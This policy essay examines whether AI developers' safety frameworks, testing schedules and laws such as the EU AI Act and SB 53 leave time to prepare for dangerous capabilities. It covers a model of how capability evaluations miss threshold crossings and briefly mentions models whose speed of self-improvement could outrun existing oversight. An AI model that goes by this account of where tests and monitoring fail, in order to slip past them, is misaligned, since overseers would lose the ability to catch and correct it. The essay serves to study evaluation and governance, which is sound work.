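Suppose that without AI there would be one attack every 20 years on average. The chance of two years without an attack is then about 90%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 82%, so two years without an attack would be weak evidence that AI had not doubled it. Even a tenfold rise would leave a 37% chance of seeing no attacks. These rates are invented, but any low rate would present the same problem. An attack may also take years to prepare, in which case the effect of a model released in 2026 would not be visible yet.

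### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Anthropic expects the present period to be risky, because models find flaws quickly while people fix them slowly. In the long run, it expects developers to use the same models to catch flaws before they release their software, which would leave attackers with much less to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that signatories to the companies' open letter similarly predicted more numerous and complicated attacks, but also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

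A simple calculation shows why the interim is dangerous. Suppose defenders have fixed a share *f* of the flaws in a system, and an attacker's model finds *k* of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one of them still works is:

1 − fᵏ

If defenders have fixed 90% of flaws and the attacker finds ten, the chance that at least one is unfixed is 65%. Fixing 99% cuts it to about 10%. Most of the protection comes from the last repairs, which organisations tend to put off. If a better model lets the attacker find 100 flaws instead of ten, the chance rises back to 63%, even with 99% fixed. The formula overstates the risk if attackers and defenders use similar models that find many of the same flaws, because defenders with early access can then fix the flaws an attacker would find first.

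AI could make most software safer while leaving some organisations more exposed than they are now. One reason for long-run optimism is that defenders own the code. They can scan it before release and fix a flaw once for every user, whereas an attacker has to start again when the flaw disappears. This argument works best for new software from companies with good security staff. It barely applies to a water utility with old controllers that nobody can update, or to a hospital that, as Ee and Kraprayoon feared, has no one to act on what a model finds.

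The same disagreement exists in cryptography. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was already choosing and testing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). A weakness found in a candidate like HAWK does far less harm than one found after a billion devices depend on it. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. Pimpale (2026) takes that possibility seriously in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, because public-key encryption depends on unproven mathematical assumptions. If they all failed, defenders would have nothing to migrate to, and people would need to share secret keys in advance to communicate privately.

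Biology is where defenders have the least reason for confidence, because no one can update people's immune systems the way they update screening software. In 2020, the first authorisation of a thoroughly tested coronavirus vaccine came nearly 11 months after the virus's genome was published, despite enormous funding and years of earlier research. Masks, air filtration and disease surveillance don't depend on knowing the pathogen, so governments can prepare them before one appears.

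## Do company rules and laws build in enough time?

Safeguards, software repairs and vaccines all take time to develop, so developers try to start preparing before a model becomes dangerous. Under their frameworks, they identify a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one, test for it regularly, and prepare safeguards once a model has it. For example, a developer worried about models that can break into well-defended networks might start preparing when a model can break into a poorly defended one.

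Developers schedule tests by months or by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's, from September 2023, called for them after every fourfold increase and every three months. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in post-training.

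Anthropic added a safety buffer. A model that showed no warning signs was supposed to stay below the danger threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The next test would come after a fourfold increase at the latest, so in the worst case safeguards had to be ready within a further 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4).

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its change log that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. One round of tests also finished three days late. In October 2024 the company lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushed testers do a worse job of drawing out a model's abilities. That argument is reasonable, but the longer interval also doubles the time a new ability can go unnoticed. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates for cyber horizons, it grows about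 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six.

In the worst case, the warning ability appears the day after a test. Let *g* be the gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one, *i* the interval between tests and *p* the time needed to prepare. The developer is ready in time only if:

g > i + p

If a company tests its models every six months and needs three months to prepare, the time between one capability level and the next has to be longer than nine months. OpenAI's models took six months to go from "High" in cybersecurity to suspected "Critical".

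### What the companies promise now

Anthropic has changed its promises considerably. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. This version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

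The clearest promise to delay development in Anthropic's policy applies when the company is well ahead. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger this promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, so Anthropic went beyond what they require when it withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026.

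Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but this rule covers only risks from misaligned models and automated research, not misuse. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request an outside review.

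GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. It also warns that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Anthropic might not have kept its old promise when tested, but outsiders can no longer count on the company to stop at a given level of danger.

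OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High capability, and during development for one that reaches Critical capability. It puts more emphasis on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, along with occasional deeper checks. But *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* points out that the company can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the structure more sensible than before but objects that the sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI has to be that they work.

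| Company and version | When it checks | What a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, plus analyses of much more capable models | Safeguards at least as strong as its present ones for weapons; a promise to delay only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | During development and before release | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
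| Google DeepMind, first version, May 2024 | Aimed for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of post-training progress | A response plan once a model sets off an early alert |

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The warning step worked as intended that year when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early alert.

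### What if there is no warning?

All three frameworks depend on warning abilities appearing long enough before dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among several assumptions that developers cannot yet justify. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". Some abilities probably come in a predictable order. A model will likely be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated ones with hidden back doors. But no method can show that a chosen warning ability must come first, or predict how large the gap will be.

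Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up paper describes two ways the warning can fail. First, the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, so the dangerous one appears before the next scheduled test. Mythos Preview came close to this when it reached eight-hour cyber tasks much sooner than AISI's published trend implied. Second, the two abilities may appear together, perhaps because a new training method improves both at once. More frequent testing would then find the danger sooner but could not provide a warning.

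Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about misuse than about models that misbehave on their own. Even without a warning, a thorough test of the finished model can reveal a dangerous ability, and the developer can withhold the model. Withholding the model protects the public only if nobody steals it, and does not stop a rival from developing the same ability. A missed warning therefore hurts defenders outside the company most, because they cannot postpone anyone's release.

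They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to check the justifications. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, development of high-risk systems would stop. Since they also judge that nobody can robustly justify the gap, a strict regulator might have to stop such development immediately. That would be a much bigger step than requiring disclosure, and the case for it depends on how likely the missed danger is and how much damage it could do.

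### A model of early warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, use mathematics to show how testing can succeed or fail as AI gets more dangerous. They put danger on a single scale, *y*. An AI system's true level at time *t* is *yₜ*, which the testers cannot see. What they do see is the highest level that their tests detect:

ŷ = sup(y : M(y) = 1)

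Here M(y) = 1 means that the tests have detected danger level *y*, and "sup" picks out the highest such level. The quality of the tests at each level is their *sensitivity*, r(y), defined as the rate at which they detect that a system can achieve danger *y*, ignoring any tests for greater danger. The probability that the testers' estimate is no higher than a given value ŷ is then:

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

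In words, the more sensitive the tests are between the estimate and the truth, the less likely they are to miss that whole range. Bova and colleagues use this to calculate how far the estimate falls short on average, and the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a danger threshold, *y\**:

Bias = E[ŷ | yₜ] − yₜ

Detection likelihood = 1 − F(y\*)

The model rules out false alarms, so the tests never find more danger than there is. The bias is therefore negative, and its size is what matters. A third quantity, the expected lag, is the average delay between crossing the threshold and detecting it, counting only the crossings that testers eventually detect.

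In the paper's main example, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by 1 each time step and has a threshold at 5. One set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other. If each set's detection rate is the same at every danger level, the better set has an expected lag of 0.5 steps, while the weaker set has an expected lag of 1.5 steps and misses the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time.

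The results get much worse if the tests lose sensitivity soon after the threshold. When the detection rate falls to 0.1 at level 6, the better tests miss the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker ones 40%. The weaker tests' expected lag drops to 1.27 steps, but only because it excludes the crossings they never detect. If the threshold lies beyond where sensitivity falls, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. AISI faced a practical version of this problem in May 2026, when its longest cyber tasks had become too easy for the best models.

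Testers who check only around the threshold see little of the rise towards it, so society may be unprepared when they detect the danger. If they test only just beyond the levels they have already seen, their errors build up over time. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the present frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also conclude that the longer testers wait to build good tests, the more they must spend in a shorter time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

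Competition makes this harder. In one simulation, developers fund new tests well at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing models grow. The early tests stay accurate for a while, which can mislead people into thinking they understand the danger. The error then grows quickly near the threshold.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and a time step could be a week or a year. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer any sensitivity from real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. The model is useful for deciding which tests to build next, but it cannot show whether three months or six is a safe interval.

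### OpenAI rewrites its rules

Companies can also reach a threshold before they have decided what it requires. In April 2025, OpenAI stated in its framework that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or hacking. Three months later, it treated a model as High in biology, and less than 16 months after the statement, it suspected that a model was Critical in cybersecurity.

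OpenAI's framework had not yet specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. It only committed the company to halting further development until it had done so. When OpenAI came to suspect that Astra was Critical, it paused only the work that did not meet its new security rules. A rule that requires a company to pause can still be useful, but it does not shorten the time needed to work out which safeguards are good enough.

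On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching capability levels it had described years earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Most of the framework dated from 2023, which OpenAI said was well before its models approached these abilities. The company was also introducing safeguards earlier in development and strengthening monitoring throughout.

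Applying safeguards earlier addresses a weakness in the old approach, since a model can do harm inside a company before release. The next threshold, Critical, could leave even less time. Under the 2025 framework, one sign that a model is Critical in self-improvement is that it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI warned that its existing oversight might then not be enough to identify and reduce new risks.

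### How much time does the law secure?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of training compute. That can give officials months of notice about how much compute the model will use in training, but not about what it will be able to do.

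The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the July 2025 code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. That is about four weeks, much longer than the few days some outside testers have had. In the longest case documented for a recent model when that survey appeared, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and actively tested it for three weeks.

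Twenty business days is enough for question sets, cyber ranges and a fair amount of expert red-teaming. Hong and colleagues' participants spent twice that long in the laboratory, and the results then had to be analysed. If AI research ever sped up to the rate in OpenAI's example, an entire model generation would last only twenty business days.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, does not require a fixed amount of testing time. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. A developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there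 is an imminent danger to life, but those deadlines start after the incident has occurred.

The law is meant to generate evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Gathering evidence first is a sensible response to the evidence dilemma if serious harm comes gradually, because lawmakers can tighten the rules as reports come in. It gives much less protection against a sudden jump in AI ability.

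In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing models' cyber abilities. Officials finished it by August, which is very fast for government, but companies can decline to take part. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the order should have made testing mandatory and covered biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as well as hacking.

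| Rule | Legal force | Testing time secured before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with a binding law | At least 20 business days for most serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | None fixed |
| US cyber-testing framework | Voluntary | None that a company has to accept |

Company rules can be stricter than the law. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian requirements, it said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. But a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

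### Sixty days or fourteen?

Some people in the industry now want to slow development itself. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

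In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version and is delaying the first stage of training for a new model by six weeks.

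Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would postpone them by roughly two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are median estimates from very uncertain forecasts, and none is specific to hacking or biology.

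Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more critical and treats the 14 days as almost meaningless. He considers a scenario with six more generations of Claude, in which the 14-day waits would total 84 days, about as long as the wait Amodei's proposed law would impose for a single model.

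For misuse, 60 to 90 days would be useful but limited. It is longer than the time between OpenAI's first suspicion and its release of Astra, and about as long as Anthropic took between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. It would also be long enough for the average repair of a serious software flaw, but not to clear the backlog of thousands of flaws or replace old cryptography.

A waiting period before public use would do more to keep a new model from criminals. However, *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against relying on one unless companies also delay development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that employees could misuse an unreleased model and thieves could steal its weights. METR recommends testing earlier and forecasting abilities before training begins.

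#### Who would agree to wait?

Competition is the most familiar objection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off slowing down together. Altman, long a supporter of fast progress, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can prepare for new abilities. A law could solve the problem among American companies by making them all wait.

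It could not bind companies in China. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore wants an international agreement. A wait of two or three months to prepare for misuse does not need to solve that larger problem. But if it also delayed public release, the best Chinese open models could catch up during the wait, since the strongest was only about three months behind on general ability in early December.

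A strong objection to a wait before public use is that it would delay defenders too. Small security teams might get a new model no sooner than attackers can download a comparable one. An exception for vetted defenders would help those who can pass the vetting. Amodei's proposal largely avoids the problem because it restricts how a developer uses its own new model in AI research, so the company could still give that model to software maintainers on the first day.

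A badly designed waiting period could also discourage testing. If a worrying result triggers the wait, a company has a reason to postpone the test, choose an easier one or explain the result away. Bova and colleagues describe the last of these as motivated reasoning, in which staff dismiss early warnings as false alarms, especially when a deadline is close.

Making every significantly more capable model wait, whatever its test results, removes much of that incentive. But it also gives companies a reason to release improvements in steps too small to count as significant. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement. In practice, someone has to decide which models must wait. Amodei would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could let them see an improvement before the company announces it. Anthropic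 has begun working with such evaluators, but the company itself decides which models are subject to its voluntary 14-day wait.
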